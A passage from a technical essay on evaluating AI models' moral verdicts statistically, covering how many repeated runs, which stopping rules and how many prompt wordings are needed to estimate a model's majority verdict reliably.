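| 0.80 | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0.4% | 7 |
| 0.70 | 21.6% | 16.3% | 5.0% | 15 |
| 0.60 | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% | about 65 |
| 0.55 | 42.5% | 40.7% | 34.6% | about 270 |

An odd number of runs is best. If the evaluator breaks ties at random, four runs give exactly the same error as three.

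At a true share of 0.50, as in *Diary*, no number of runs is enough, because there is no majority verdict to find. An odd number of runs will still always produce a winner, but the answer key won't show that it won by chance.

Suppose that 180 of the evaluator's 200 dilemmas are like *Spare Key*, 15 are like *Letter* and 5 are like *Diary*. Excluding the 5 like *Diary*, one run per question gives 13 or 14 wrong majority verdicts, five runs give 2 or 3, and fifteen give fewer than 1. With five or more runs, nearly all of the errors are on the 15 close questions like *Letter*.

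### Why close questions cost so much

The *top-two gap*, written Δ, is the difference between the two largest verdict shares. It is 0.40 for *Letter* and 0.10 for a question with a 55–45 split. After *n* runs, the most common verdict leads the second by *n*Δ runs on average, while chance typically moves the lead by about √*n*. With 25 runs on *Letter*, the expected lead is 10 and chance moves it by about 5, so the lead rarely reverses. With 25 runs on the 55–45 question, the expected lead is 2.5 and chance still moves it by about 5, which is enough to reverse it.

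The number of runs needed depends on the ratio of the expected lead to the effect of chance, which is roughly √*n* × Δ. If the gap Δ halves, keeping this ratio constant takes four times as many runs, so the number needed grows as 1/Δ². For two answers and a 5% error, it is about 2.7 × (1 − Δ²)/Δ², which gives the 65 and 270 in the table.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *BARS* that when a question has two possible answers, any method that reliably identifies the majority answer needs an average number of runs at least proportional to 1/Δ².

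With three or more answers, the exact calculation has to cover every possible set of counts, which is practical up to about 50 runs. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, give a simpler bound for any number of runs. If a question has *k* possible answers, the reference error is at most (*k* − 1) × exp(−*n*Δ²/2). For an error of ε it is therefore enough to draw

*n* = (2/Δ²) × ln((*k* − 1)/ε)

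runs. The bound is safe but generous. On *Letter* it asks for 38 runs where the exact calculation asks for 15. A third possible answer would raise the bound to 47, so the number of answers matters much less than the gap.

The evaluator can't use any of these formulas to set the number of runs for a new question in advance, because the gap is unknown until the runs are in. A pilot can give an estimate of typical gaps. The evaluator can also apply a stopping rule as the runs come in, so that the number of runs adapts to each question.

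### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

At temperature zero, where the provider allows it, twenty runs on *Letter* would amount to one observation. They would give the same verdict every time, or nearly so, and the estimated standard error would be zero or close to it even though only one line of reasoning had been sampled. Cordero-Encinar and Duncan explain that always picking the most likely next token yields a single path of reasoning, and the model may commit early to a bad one.

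At temperature zero, every run can end in the minority verdict. Suppose that 30% of sampled runs on *Letter* open with the old warning and end in "not permissible". The other 70% are split among three other openings, each with a probability of at most 25%, and end in "permissible". At temperature zero the model always takes the likeliest opening, which is the old warning, so every run ends in "not permissible".

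Intermediate temperatures raise a milder version of the same problem. In *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that votes on mathematics problems settled after fewer runs at lower temperatures, but at a different accuracy. Lowering the temperature to save runs may therefore change the majority verdict. It is usually better to keep the temperature that the model's users get and accept the resulting variation.

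### The Beta rule

Drawing the same number of runs for every question is wasteful. *Spare Key* hardly needs more than one run, while a question whose verdicts split 60–40 needs 65. A stopping rule ends the sampling on a question once one verdict has a convincing lead in the running counts.

The best-known rule of this kind comes from a 2023 method called Adaptive-Consistency. Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, describe how it works:

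1. Before any runs, treat every possible share of the leading answer, from 0 to 1, as equally likely.
2. After each run, count the votes for the leader (*v*₁) and the runner-up (*v*₂), and update the belief about the share with Bayes' rule. The result is a standard curve, the Beta distribution with parameters *v*₁ + 1 and *v*₂ + 1.
3. Add up the part of the curve above 0.5. This is the probability, given the starting belief, that the leader is the true majority.
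4. Stop if the probability is above a threshold such as 0.95, and otherwise draw another run.

A count of 5–0 gives a probability of 0.984. One dissenting run makes it 5–1 and lowers the probability to 0.9375. With a threshold of 0.95, the rule stops at 4–0 (0.969) but continues at 5–1.

The rule needs few runs and works well on a question like *Letter*, where a threshold of 0.95 gives it about a 1.2% chance of stopping on the wrong verdict within 20 runs. But it makes more errors on closer questions. If the true share is 0.55, it stops on the wrong verdict within 20 runs about 9% of the time, nearly twice the 5% that the threshold seems to imply. On *Diary*, where neither answer leads, it still stops within 20 runs about 33% of the time. Qiu, Artola Velasco and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026) warn in *Strategic Self-Consistency* that the threshold does not necessarily bound the error.

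### Why checking after every run needs a different method

These errors happen because every run gives the rule another chance to stop. On *Diary*, a lead that would be impressive after a number of runs fixed in advance is quite likely to appear at some point. If the evaluator kept adding runs indefinitely, the Beta rule would be certain to stop on *Diary* eventually. Statisticians call this problem *optional stopping*.

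The accuracy of the stated probabilities also depends on the starting belief. If the shares across the test set were spread evenly from 0 to 1, the probabilities would be right on average, even with constant checking. But moral test sets may contain many near-unanimous questions and a cluster of close ones, and the rule is overconfident on the close ones.

*Anytime-valid* methods give a guarantee that holds however often the evaluator checks and whenever the sampling stops. They are easiest to understand as bets. A gambler starts with 1 dollar and before each run on *Letter* stakes 40% of the current money on "permissible", at even odds. A win multiplies the money by 1.4, and a loss by 0.6. If the true share of "permissible" verdicts were 0.50 or less, the money would not grow on average, and Ville's inequality, a theorem from 1939, would limit the chance that the money *ever* reaches 20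 dollars to 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore look after every run, stop when the money reaches 20 dollars, and still have at most a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that "permissible" is the majority verdict.

If the true share is 0.70, the money compounds at an average of about 8% per run and takes about 36 runs to reach 20 dollars. A 40% stake is best here because it equals the top-two gap, but a real evaluator doesn't know that gap. Practical rules therefore split the starting money across many different stakes, which requires some extra runs.

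### The prior-posterior-ratio rule

*PAC Mode Estimation using PPR Martingale Confidence Sequences* (Jain, Nair and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a rule that is as easy to apply as the Beta rule. For two answers, it amounts to dividing the starting money evenly over every possible stake on either answer. The evaluator starts from the same even belief and updates it in the same way, but checks the height of the belief curve at exactly 0.5, where the two answers tie, rather than how much of the belief lies above 0.5. The curve starts at a height of 1 everywhere, and sampling stops when its height at 0.5 has fallen to the tolerated error δ, such as 0.05.

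With two answers and *n* = *v*₁ + *v*₂ runs, the height is

(*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *v*₁) / 2ⁿ,

where C(*n*, *v*₁) is the number of orders in which the votes could have arrived. At 7–0 the height is 8/128 = 0.063, so sampling goes on. At 8–0 it is 9/256 = 0.035, and sampling stops. The table compares the earliest stopping points of the two rules:

| Dissenting runs | Beta rule, threshold 0.95 | Prior-posterior-ratio rule, error 5% |
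|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4–0 | 8–0 |
| 1 | 6–1 | 11–1 |
| 2 | 8–2 | 14–2 |
| 3 | 9–3 | 16–3 |

The extra runs give the evaluator a guarantee that holds whatever the true share is. If there is a majority verdict, the chance of ever stopping on the wrong verdict is at most 5%. On *Diary*, the chance of ever stopping is at most 5%. The guarantee assumes only that the runs are independent draws from the same distribution. With *k* possible answers, the evaluator applies the formula to the top two counts and lowers the limit to δ/(*k* − 1).

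In Jain and colleagues' simulations, this rule needed fewer samples than every competitor with the same guarantee. They also prove that the average number of samples it needs approaches the theoretical minimum as the tolerated error approaches zero. But Qiu and colleagues note that it can be overly conservative at practical sample sizes. If the counts on *Letter* follow the true share, sampling stops after 60 runs, at 42–18. That is four times the 15 runs in the earlier table, but 15 is enough only for someone who already knows that the share is 0.70.

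### Certificates for longer lists of answers

Two newer methods were built for open-ended tasks, where a model may give dozens of different answers that the evaluator can't list beforehand.

Cordero-Encinar and Duncan's *Martingale Majority Certificate* uses two bets in parallel. One backs the current leader against the current runner-up, and the other backs the leader against all the remaining answers combined. Both bets fix the leader and runner-up before each run, so a run can't influence the bet it settles. Sampling stops when both bets have won enough, and the chance that the leader is then not the true majority verdict is at most the chosen error rate. The method assumes independent runs and a single most common answer, but the evaluator doesn't need to know how many answers are possible.

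The bet against all remaining answers combined makes the certificate hard to obtain. Suppose a question has five answers, one with a share of 0.40 and four with 0.15 each. The leader is far ahead of every rival, but the three answers other than the leader and the runner-up add up to 0.45, which is more than the leader's share, so that bet will tend to lose.

*CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, May 2026) removed this obstacle. Its method tests whether one answer, named by the evaluator before sampling, is the single most common one. It uses a betting test to compare the named answer with its strongest rival so far. It also computes a lower limit for the named answer's share and an upper limit for the share of any answer that has not yet appeared. Sampling stops when the named answer has passed the betting test and the lower limit exceeds the upper one. In a simulation that resembled typical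 model output, CITE confirmed the right answer in 93% of trials with a budget of 512 samples, while the Martingale Majority Certificate did so in at most 0.2%, even with 2,048.

Like the other rules, CITE assumes independent runs, but it also requires the evaluator to name the answer without looking at the runs. Ota and colleagues leave open whether a version that tests whichever answer is leading would be as fast. The requirement suits the comparison of quick and deliberated verdicts fairly well, because the evaluator can name the model's quick verdict and test whether it is also the most common deliberated one. If sampling ends without a certificate, the quick verdict may be a minority verdict or the question may be close.

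When a moral question has two or three fixed answers, protection against unseen answers is unnecessary, and the simpler prior-posterior-ratio rule is enough.

### BARS: stopping, voting or refusing

All these rules can run for a very long time on a close question. BARS, which Liu and colleagues published in November 2026, starts from a fixed budget and adds the option of giving no answer. It works as follows:

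1. After each run, estimate the top-two gap and a margin of error for it.
2. If the gap minus the margin exceeds a chosen threshold, continue until a set number of runs in a row agree, then return the majority of all runs so far.
3. If this hasn't happened by a set point, check whether the remaining budget would be enough to identify the majority, given a cautious estimate of the gap.
4. If it would, spend the rest of the budget and return the majority. If it wouldn't, refuse.

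BARS has two modes. In the certified mode, the margin of error holds after every run simultaneously, and Liu and colleagues prove limits on the probability of a wrong answer. This mode assumes independent runs, a single most common answer and a known maximum number of answers. It also needs many runs. With ten possible answers and a threshold of 0.1, the rule needs roughly 90 to 200 runs before it can stop when the gap is 0.8, depending on the form of the bound. It needs 1,600 to 2,000 runs for a gap of 0.4, as in *Letter*, and more than 20,000 for a gap of 0.2.

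The practical mode uses a margin of two standard errors, and no proof supports it. In simulations with a gap of 0.4, it returned an answer 97% of the time, after 39 runs on average, and 0.2% of its answers were wrong. With a gap of 0.05, it returned no answer 85% of the time, and 23% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Liu and colleagues then tested the practical mode on 80 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and 80 harder competition problems from MATH. They ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, up to 16 times on each question.

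| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Questions BARS answered | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Accuracy on those questions | 93.8% | 82.5% |
| Average runs per question | 6.21 | 7.76 |
| Accuracy of an 8-run vote on all questions | 88.8% | 70.0% |
| Accuracy of a 16-run vote on all questions | 88.8% | 73.8% |

The higher accuracy comes from leaving questions out. BARS refused 15 GSM8K questions and 40 MATH questions, of which a 16-run vote would have got 10 and 26 right, respectively. Each set has only 80 questions, so the differences in accuracy could also be due to chance. A simpler rule based on agreement within a window of three runs answered every question and matched the 16-run vote on both sets, using 4.26 and 6.04 runs on average. The Martingale Majority Certificate used 15.8 runs on average, out of a budget of 16.

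Refusal is the part of BARS most worth borrowing for a moral reference, because it lets the evaluator mark a question as undecided instead of recording a verdict reached by chance. The results also show that being undecided within 16 runs is only loosely related to being unanswerable.

### Early stopping distorts the share

A stopping rule that gets the majority verdict right can still overestimate that verdict's share, because sampling tends to stop when the leading verdict is overrepresented by chance. On *Letter*, the Beta rule stops at 4–0 for "permissible" in 24% of cases, which gives an estimated share of 1.00. Other sequences run longer and give estimates closer to the true share of 0.70. With a limit of 20 runs, the estimates average 0.77. Anytime-valid rules don't remove this bias, because their guarantee covers which verdict leads, not the size of its lead.

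The simplest remedy is to draw a fixed number of runs whenever the whole distribution matters. The evaluator can also correct the share exactly, because the first run alone is an unbiased, though very noisy, estimate of it. To do this, the evaluator lists every order in which the final counts could have arrived without triggering an earlier stop, then takes the fraction that begin with "permissible". For example, if the Beta rule stops at 6–1 in favor of "permissible", the dissenting run must have been among the first four, since otherwise sampling would have ended at 4–0. Three of these four orders begin with "permissible", so the corrected share is 0.75, while the uncorrected share is 6/7, or 0.86.

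An evaluator could combine the advantages of both approaches in two stages. In the first, they would draw 20 runs on each of the 200 dilemmas (4,000 in total) and estimate the shares from these runs alone. The prior-posterior-ratio rule then determines which questions need more runs. At 20 runs it requires a count of at least 17–3, which about 98% of questions like *Spare Key* would reach. In the second stage, the evaluator would keep sampling only the remaining questions, where more runs might change the answer, perhaps up to 100 runs each. At 100 runs, a count of 66–34 is enough. Most questions like *Letter* would be settled by then, but questions like *Diary* would usually remain open.

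### Using stored runs to choose the number

An evaluator with a large pool of stored runs can work out how a smaller number would have performed without generating new ones. They can take every possible subset of, say, five runs and count how many subsets have a given majority verdict.

Suppose that 14 of 20 stored runs on *Letter* ended in "permissible". There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 runs, and "permissible" has the majority in 13,468 of them, or 87%. *Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) gives an efficient way to do this calculation exactly for any number of answers, using only the count for each answer. Earlier studies often drew a few thousand random subsets instead, which adds unnecessary noise.

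Gui and colleagues prove that, for independent runs, the result is an unbiased estimate of how often a fresh vote of the same size would return a given answer, provided the evaluator chose that answer independently of the pool. Scoring the subsets against the pool's own majority makes small votes look somewhat better than they are, because the same runs determine both the votes and the target answer. If this bias matters, the evaluator can take the target answer from a separate batch of runs.

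The logs must record each run's answer, not just whether it matched an answer key, because the accuracy of a vote also depends on how much the wrong answers agree. Gui and colleagues give an example in which 8 of 20 runs are correct. A vote among nine of those runs is right 20.5% of the time if the 12 wrong runs all give the same answer, but 97.8% of the time if they all give different ones.

### More runs can settle on a wrong answer

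More runs help identify the model's most common verdict, but that verdict may still be wrong. As the number of runs grows, the observed share of each answer approaches its true share, so the vote settles on the most common answer. Accuracy on the question then approaches 100% if that answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Over a whole test set, the accuracy of voting therefore can't exceed, in the limit, the fraction of questions on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick call this limit the *modal ceiling*, after the mode, the most common value in a set of data.

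They measured the ceiling on the 500 mathematics problems mentioned earlier, using Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. The correct answer appeared at least once in 256 attempts on 88% of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. On the other 43%, the model produced the correct answer but gave another answer more often. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) includes the same condition in its mathematics: the probability that a vote is wrong falls exponentially with the number of runs, provided the correct answer is the most common one.

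*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measures how often voting over repeated runs makes a correct answer less likely. Two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, answered each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level multiple-choice science test, 64 times. Compared with a single run, a vote over 64 runs lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because voting helped a great deal on a minority of questions.

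Voting can lower accuracy. If 30% of runs give the right answer to a question and 45% agree on the same wrong one, a single run is right 30% of the time, but a vote over many runs is almost never right. Strong agreement did not reliably show whether an answer was right. On the questions where the runs agreed most, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama, on a test where guessing is right about 25% of the time.

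These studies used small models on math and science questions with answer keys, and the evaluations of BARS and CITE also used such tasks. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about moral verdicts from current models. Moral test sets probably have a different mix of easy and close questions, and without an answer key nobody can measure a ceiling or a backfire rate on them. Evaluators have to use a pilot on their own test set to estimate how many runs a typical question needs.

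The mathematics carries over to moral verdicts because it depends only on independent draws from a fixed set of answers. The table of reference errors, the extra runs needed for small gaps and the guarantees of the stopping rules hold for "permissible" and "not permissible" just as they do for numbers. The result also still converges on the most common answer, so if 70% of the runs on *Letter* overlook a consideration that the other 30% notice, the majority verdict of a thousand runs will almost certainly be that of the 70%. The evaluator can't detect this from the counts, but can read some of the dissenting runs on important questions to see whether they contain a reason that the majority missed.

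## Varying the wording and answer format

Running one prompt a thousand times gives a precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but part of the result may be specific to it. Suppose the prompt for *Letter* ends with "Is it permissible for the manager to leave out the warning?" and the model says it is in 70% of a thousand runs. The standard error of that share is only 1.4 percentage points. But the model might judge the omission permissible in only 55% of runs if the prompt ended with "Is it wrong for the manager to leave out the warning?", and the first thousand runs would not reveal this.

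### What repeated runs leave out

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) borrows two terms from psychological testing for this distinction. *Test-retest reliability* is consistency across runs of the same prompt, and *parallel-forms reliability* is consistency across differently worded prompts with the same meaning.

A model can answer consistently when a prompt is repeated but contradict itself when the question is reworded. Huang sent some prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.5 again after two weeks, with reasoning off, and 98.8% of the answers were the same. But on yes/no questions that listed "yes" first, the model answered "no" roughly 95% of the time, whether Huang asked if it approved of an action or if it opposed it.

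More data can even make the conclusion worse. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, had three AI judges compare pairs of chatbot replies under five versions of a prompt. A 95% confidence interval based on one judge and one version should contain the average over all fifteen combinations about 95% of the time. With 100 comparisons it roughly did, but with 2,000 it did only 78% of the time. The extra data narrowed the interval around the average for one combination, which differed slightly from the overall average. Some of this error came from the choice of judge, but using a single wording causes the same problem.

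People's moral judgments also shift with the order and wording of questions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes this and says it is unsettled whether the effects are larger in models. A model's sensitivity to wording is therefore a good reason to average its verdicts over several wordings rather than dismiss them.

### How much the presentation matters

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva took 2,939 posts from the Reddit forum they used in their debate study. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite each post in eleven ways and asked four other models whether the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one was at fault. A *flip* is a verdict that differs from the model's majority verdict over three runs of the original post.

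Surface edits removed a sentence, or changed or added an irrelevant detail such as the weather. Point-of-view edits retold the story in the third person, or kept the first person but dropped the forum's jargon. In another test, the researchers changed the prompt instead of the posts. They either asked for the explanation before the verdict or moved the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message developers use for standing instructions.

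The table shows the percentage of verdicts that flipped. For comparison, the "Reruns" column shows how often three runs of the unchanged prompt did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Reruns | Surface edits | Point of view | Explanation first | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.9% | 7.3% | 17.2% | 21% | 39% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 6.2% | 7.1% | 22.8% | 13% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.4% | 8.2% | 27.0% | 27% | 19% |
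| Qwen2.5-72B | 9.8% | 7.6% | 30.2% | 30% | 21% |
| All four | 8.3% | 7.5% | 24.3% | 22.8% | 22.5% |

Surface edits flipped about as many verdicts as reruns seem to. This comparison slightly understates the edits' effect, because three runs have more chances to disagree with each other than one new run has to differ from their majority. With two possible answers, a new run differs from the majority one third to two thirds as often as the three runs disagree, so a fairer baseline would be 3% to 6%. The edits probably changed some verdicts, but not many.

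Changing the point of view flipped far more verdicts than run-to-run variation would. On 37.9% of the posts, the verdict stayed the same under every surface edit but flipped when the point of view changed.

The system-prompt results are the most striking because the instructions stayed the same and only their location changed. GPT-4.1 was the most consistent model across reruns but the least consistent here, so consistency across reruns is not evidence of consistency across wordings. Each figure in the last two columns is based on 100 posts per model, so where the table shows 39%, the true rate could easily be 30% or 48%. The flips from asking for the explanation first reflect both the change in wording and the added deliberation.

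In a larger test on 1,200 original and rewritten posts, verdicts under the two altered prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. Agreement would probably be higher on a natural mix of posts. The sample contained equal numbers of the four verdicts, but in the full set more than half of the verdicts blame the other party, and those verdicts are the most stable.

Since a reference consists of deliberated verdicts, it matters whether reasoning makes a model less sensitive to the prompt. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva gave the 1,200 posts to four reasoning models: o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking. The reasoning models' overall flip rate was 19.4%, at best a small improvement on the ordinary models' 22% to 28% between pairs of structured prompts.

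When the reasoning models rechecked their conclusions under every prompt, their verdicts agreed across prompts 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% when they never rechecked. Different models tended to recheck on the same posts, which suggests that ambiguous posts lead to both rechecking and changed verdicts, rather than rechecking making the verdicts unstable.

Ambiguity also predicted flips in the ordinary models. The predicted chance of a flip was 15% to 25% when a model's verdicts on the original post were nearly unanimous, and 35% to 55% when they were moderately spread out. *Letter* and *Diary* are therefore more susceptible to wording effects than *Spare Key*, and an evaluator who can test extra wordings on only some questions should choose the close ones.

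### Separating the verdict from the form of the answer

Some of the variation between wordings follows a pattern, and an evaluator can cancel it by asking questions in matched pairs. Huang did this with the 20 dilemmas mentioned earlier. Several of the ten models ran at more than one reasoning setting, which made 23 configurations.

For *Letter*, one such pair would be "Do you approve of leaving out the warning?" and "Do you oppose leaving out the warning?" A run endorses the omission if it answers "yes" to the first or "no" to the second. Suppose 80% of runs endorse it under "approve" and 40% under "oppose". The average, 60%, is the *balanced share*. The difference, 40 points, is the pull of the form, here towards "yes".

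This works because a habit of saying "yes" raises endorsement under "approve" and lowers it under "oppose". If the habit shifts each rate by 20 points, averaging the two rates cancels it and leaves the model's stance on the action. Subtracting one rate from the other isolates the habit. In Huang's notation, where *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the endorsement rates under "approve" and "oppose", the stance is *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and the pull toward "yes" is *p*₊ − *p*₋. Here the stance is 0.20 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to a balanced share of 60%. The cancellation is exact only if the pull is equally strong in both directions.

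An evaluator would record a clear majority in favour of the omission using only "approve" and a clear majority against it using only "oppose", and more runs would increase the evaluator's confidence in either result.

The pair alone can't show whether the pull is towards the word "yes" or towards whichever option comes first. To find out, the evaluator also has to vary the order of the options:

| Question | "Yes" listed first | "No" listed first |
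|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" | 80% endorse | 70% endorse |
| "Do you oppose?" | 40% endorse | 50% endorse |
| Difference | 40 points | 20 points |

A pull towards the word "yes" would stay the same when "no" is listed first, while a pull towards the first option would reverse. The pull of the word is therefore the average of the two differences, 30 points, and the pull of the position is half the gap between them, 10 points. The balanced share over all four versions is still 60%.

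A model's preference for "yes" could also be a preference for the word itself or for affirming whatever the question proposes. To separate these, Huang used neutral labels, with "A" meaning yes and "B" meaning no in some prompts and the reverse in others. Combining the question, order and label variations gives eight versions. Averaging over all eight cancels each bias, and comparing them shows how large each bias is.

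All 23 configurations showed at least one pull that was statistically distinguishable from zero, and 20 still did after correcting for the number of tests and requiring a pull of at least 5 points. The kind of pull differed between models. With reasoning off, Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of 70 points towards the word "no" and 21 points towards the option listed last. GPT-5.6 Luna, also with reasoning off, showed almost no pull on ordinary yes/no pairs, but neutral labels revealed a pull of 42 points towards the affirmative verdict. An evaluator who had only balanced "approve" against "oppose" would have rated Luna among the least biased models.

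Luna's pull also depended on how Huang phrased the opposite question. The pull fell from 42 to 13 points, and was no longer distinguishable from zero, when Huang replaced the pair with two full questions that each proposed one of the two courses of action. "Approve" and "oppose" are not perfect opposites, because someone without a firm view can truthfully say no to both. "Permissible" and "wrong" leave less room for a middle position, so they make a better pair for a reference.

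Reasoning reduced many of these pulls. The difference between "approve" and "oppose" shrank by 70 points in Sonnet 4.5 and by 28 points in Claude Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the pull of the position but left the pull of the word. If an evaluator compares quick and deliberated verdicts using only one version of the question, a tendency to answer "no" that fades with reasoning will look like a change of moral opinion. The evaluator should therefore use the same balanced set of versions for both.

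The pulls mattered most when a model was nearly undecided. When its stance was strong, it gave the same verdict on both members of a pair, so a test set full of cases like *Spare Key* would make almost any model look free of response bias.

Huang's main results come from only 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about veterinary cases. The 1.35 million calls make the estimates for those 18 very precise, but they can't show how large the pulls would be on other dilemmas.

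### Ratings and free text

Huang also measured each model's stance in two ways that avoid yes/no answers. In one, the model rated how acceptable an action was on a graded scale, such as 0 to 10, and rated the alternative in a separate call. The stance is the first rating minus the second, after rescaling both to between 0 and 1. If leaving out the warning gets 7 out of 10 and mentioning it gets 5, the stance is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

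Huang used 24 versions of the scale, which differed in range, direction, the key word ("acceptable", "right" or "should") and the action being rated. Stances typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between versions, compared with pulls of up to 0.91 on the yes/no questions.

In the median configuration, run-to-run noise made up only 9.8% of the variance between versions, and real differences between versions made up the rest. When Huang repeated a rating prompt, the model gave the same answer on every run in 40% of cases. The choice of key word mattered most, while the choice between a 0–10 and a 0–100 range made almost no difference.

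The figure of about a tenth applies only to ratings. Reruns will usually explain a larger part of the variance in verdicts, because a verdict has to be one answer or the other. A model that leans only slightly towards "permissible" may switch between the two across reruns even if its ratings hardly move.

Huang's other method was free text. The model wrote which single course of action it would take, and a separate model classified the answer as one of the two courses or as "no clear commitment". Judges from two model families both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 responses and never assigned opposite decisions to the same response. The resulting stances correlated closely with the graded scale and with the balanced yes/no questions (a median of 0.87 for both). The methods therefore rank the dilemmas in a similar order, but they could still give different verdict shares for a particular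 dilemma.

Free text worked much less well for van Nuenen and Sachdeva. When they presented dilemmas without instructions, 21% of the responses contained no verdict. Two human annotators, working on a sample with extra ambiguous cases, agreed on how to classify only 66% of the responses. Part of the difference is that they used five categories and Huang used only three. But Huang also told the models that they had to decide, and an evaluator who uses free text should do the same.

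For questions with two fixed answers, balanced versions avoid the second model call that free text needs for every run. Free text is still a useful check on a sample of questions, especially close ones.

### Dividing calls between wordings and runs

Every extra wording leaves fewer runs for the others, so the evaluator has to decide how to divide the runs among wordings. Two variances determine the best split. The *wording variance* is the variance of the true verdict share across wordings. The *run variance* is the variance of a single run around the true share for its wording, averaged over the wordings.

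Suppose the evaluator uses *F* wordings with *R* runs each. The estimated share for one wording differs from the overall average for two reasons. The wording has a share of its own, which contributes the wording variance, and a limited number of runs estimates that share imperfectly, which contributes the run variance divided by *R*. Averaging over *F* independently chosen wordings divides the total by *F*, so the variance of the question's mean is

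wording variance/*F* + run variance/(*F* × *R*).

Suppose that the share for *Letter* averages 0.70 over all reasonable wordings and typically varies by 14 points between them. The wording variance is then 0.02 and the run variance is 0.19. Together they make 0.21, the variance of a single run in the previous section. The table shows what different designs achieve:

| Design | Variance of the mean | Standard error | Equivalent number of independent runs |
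|---|---|---|---|
| 1 wording, 12 runs | 0.036 | 19 points | 5.9 |
| 4 wordings, 3 runs each | 0.021 | 14 points | 10.1 |
| 12 wordings, 1 run each | 0.0175 | 13 points | 12 |
| 1 wording, 100 runs | 0.022 | 15 points | 9.6 |

Twelve calls spread over four wordings give a slightly better estimate than a hundred runs of one wording. More runs reduce only the second term of the formula, so with a single wording the variance cannot fall below 0.02. A single wording can also give the wrong majority verdict. If the shares follow a bell curve, about 8% of wordings have a majority for "not permissible", and more runs of one of those wordings will not correct the error.

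The last column of the table uses the *design effect*, an idea from survey research. Ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten people from ten households, because members of a household tend to resemble each other. Bay and Yearick apply the same correction to repeated attempts by a language model. If ρ is the correlation between two members of a group, *n* members are worth only

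*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, where the denominator is the design effect.

Here the groups are runs that share a wording, and ρ is the wording variance divided by the total variance, or 0.02/0.21 = 0.095. Twelve runs of one wording have a design effect of 2.05, so they are equivalent to 12/2.05 = 5.9 independent runs. As the number of runs per wording, *n*, grows, the effective number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, which is 10.5 for *Letter*. About ten runs reach half that ceiling. Each new wording raises the ceiling by 10.5, so four wordings have a ceiling of 42.

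The earlier result that runs of one prompt are independent still holds for evidence about that prompt. As evidence about the average over wordings, however, the runs share the same error because they use the same wording. Bay and Yearick grouped attempts by mathematics problem, so their measured correlations can't be used to estimate ρ for moral wordings. The correction is also exact only for the estimated share and does not directly give the reference error of a majority verdict.

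Some wording effects are common to all questions. If one set of instructions raises the share of "permissible" verdicts by 5 points on every dilemma, the average will be 5 points too high whether it covers 200 dilemmas or 2,000. Only using more wordings can reduce this error.

Wording doesn't always matter much. On a benchmark of chatbot safety, Messing found that wording accounted for less than 0.5% of the variance in the average score, while the choice of AI judge accounted for 43.8%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the prompt accounted for 2.7%. But nearly all the responses in the safety benchmark were clearly safe, and MMLU has an answer key, so the results may well differ for close moral questions, and the evaluator needs to run a pilot to find out.

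### When a rewording asks a different question

All of this assumes that the wordings pose the same moral question, and the amount of text changed is a poor guide to whether they do. Sauter and Schirmer added details of only a few words, such as turning "hostages" into "your family", but these typically made models 5 to 15 points more likely to break a moral rule. Many people believe that we owe more to our families than to strangers, so a model that changes its verdict here may be responding to a relevant fact. The average share across the two versions would not measure the model's verdict on either question.

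*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) distinguishes typos, line breaks and synonyms from changes to a prompt's structure, and treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own test. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't identify changes in moral content. A better check for those is whether someone could reasonably defend different verdicts on two versions of a prompt by pointing to the difference between them.

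Rewording *Diary* as "A mother secretly reads her daughter's private diary" adds secrecy, which matters morally. Replacing "Is it permissible to read the diary?" with "Should the parent read the diary?" also changes the question, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do. Huang's rating scales mixed "acceptable", "right" and "should", so some of the apparent inconsistency there may reflect a legitimate moral distinction.

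Point of view is harder to handle. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten posts in the Reddit study and judged that all preserved the core conflict. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva still acknowledge that changing the point of view can affect how much control the narrator seems to have, how prominent their intentions are, or how close the reader feels to them. It is probably best to build a separate reference for each point of view and compare quick verdicts with the matching one. If users will mostly describe their own conflicts to the model, it needs a first-person reference.

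Comments such as "most people I talked to say I overreacted" add evidence, even if it is weak, so they don't count as rewordings. A good judge might give that evidence some weight.

### A fixed set of wordings or a sample

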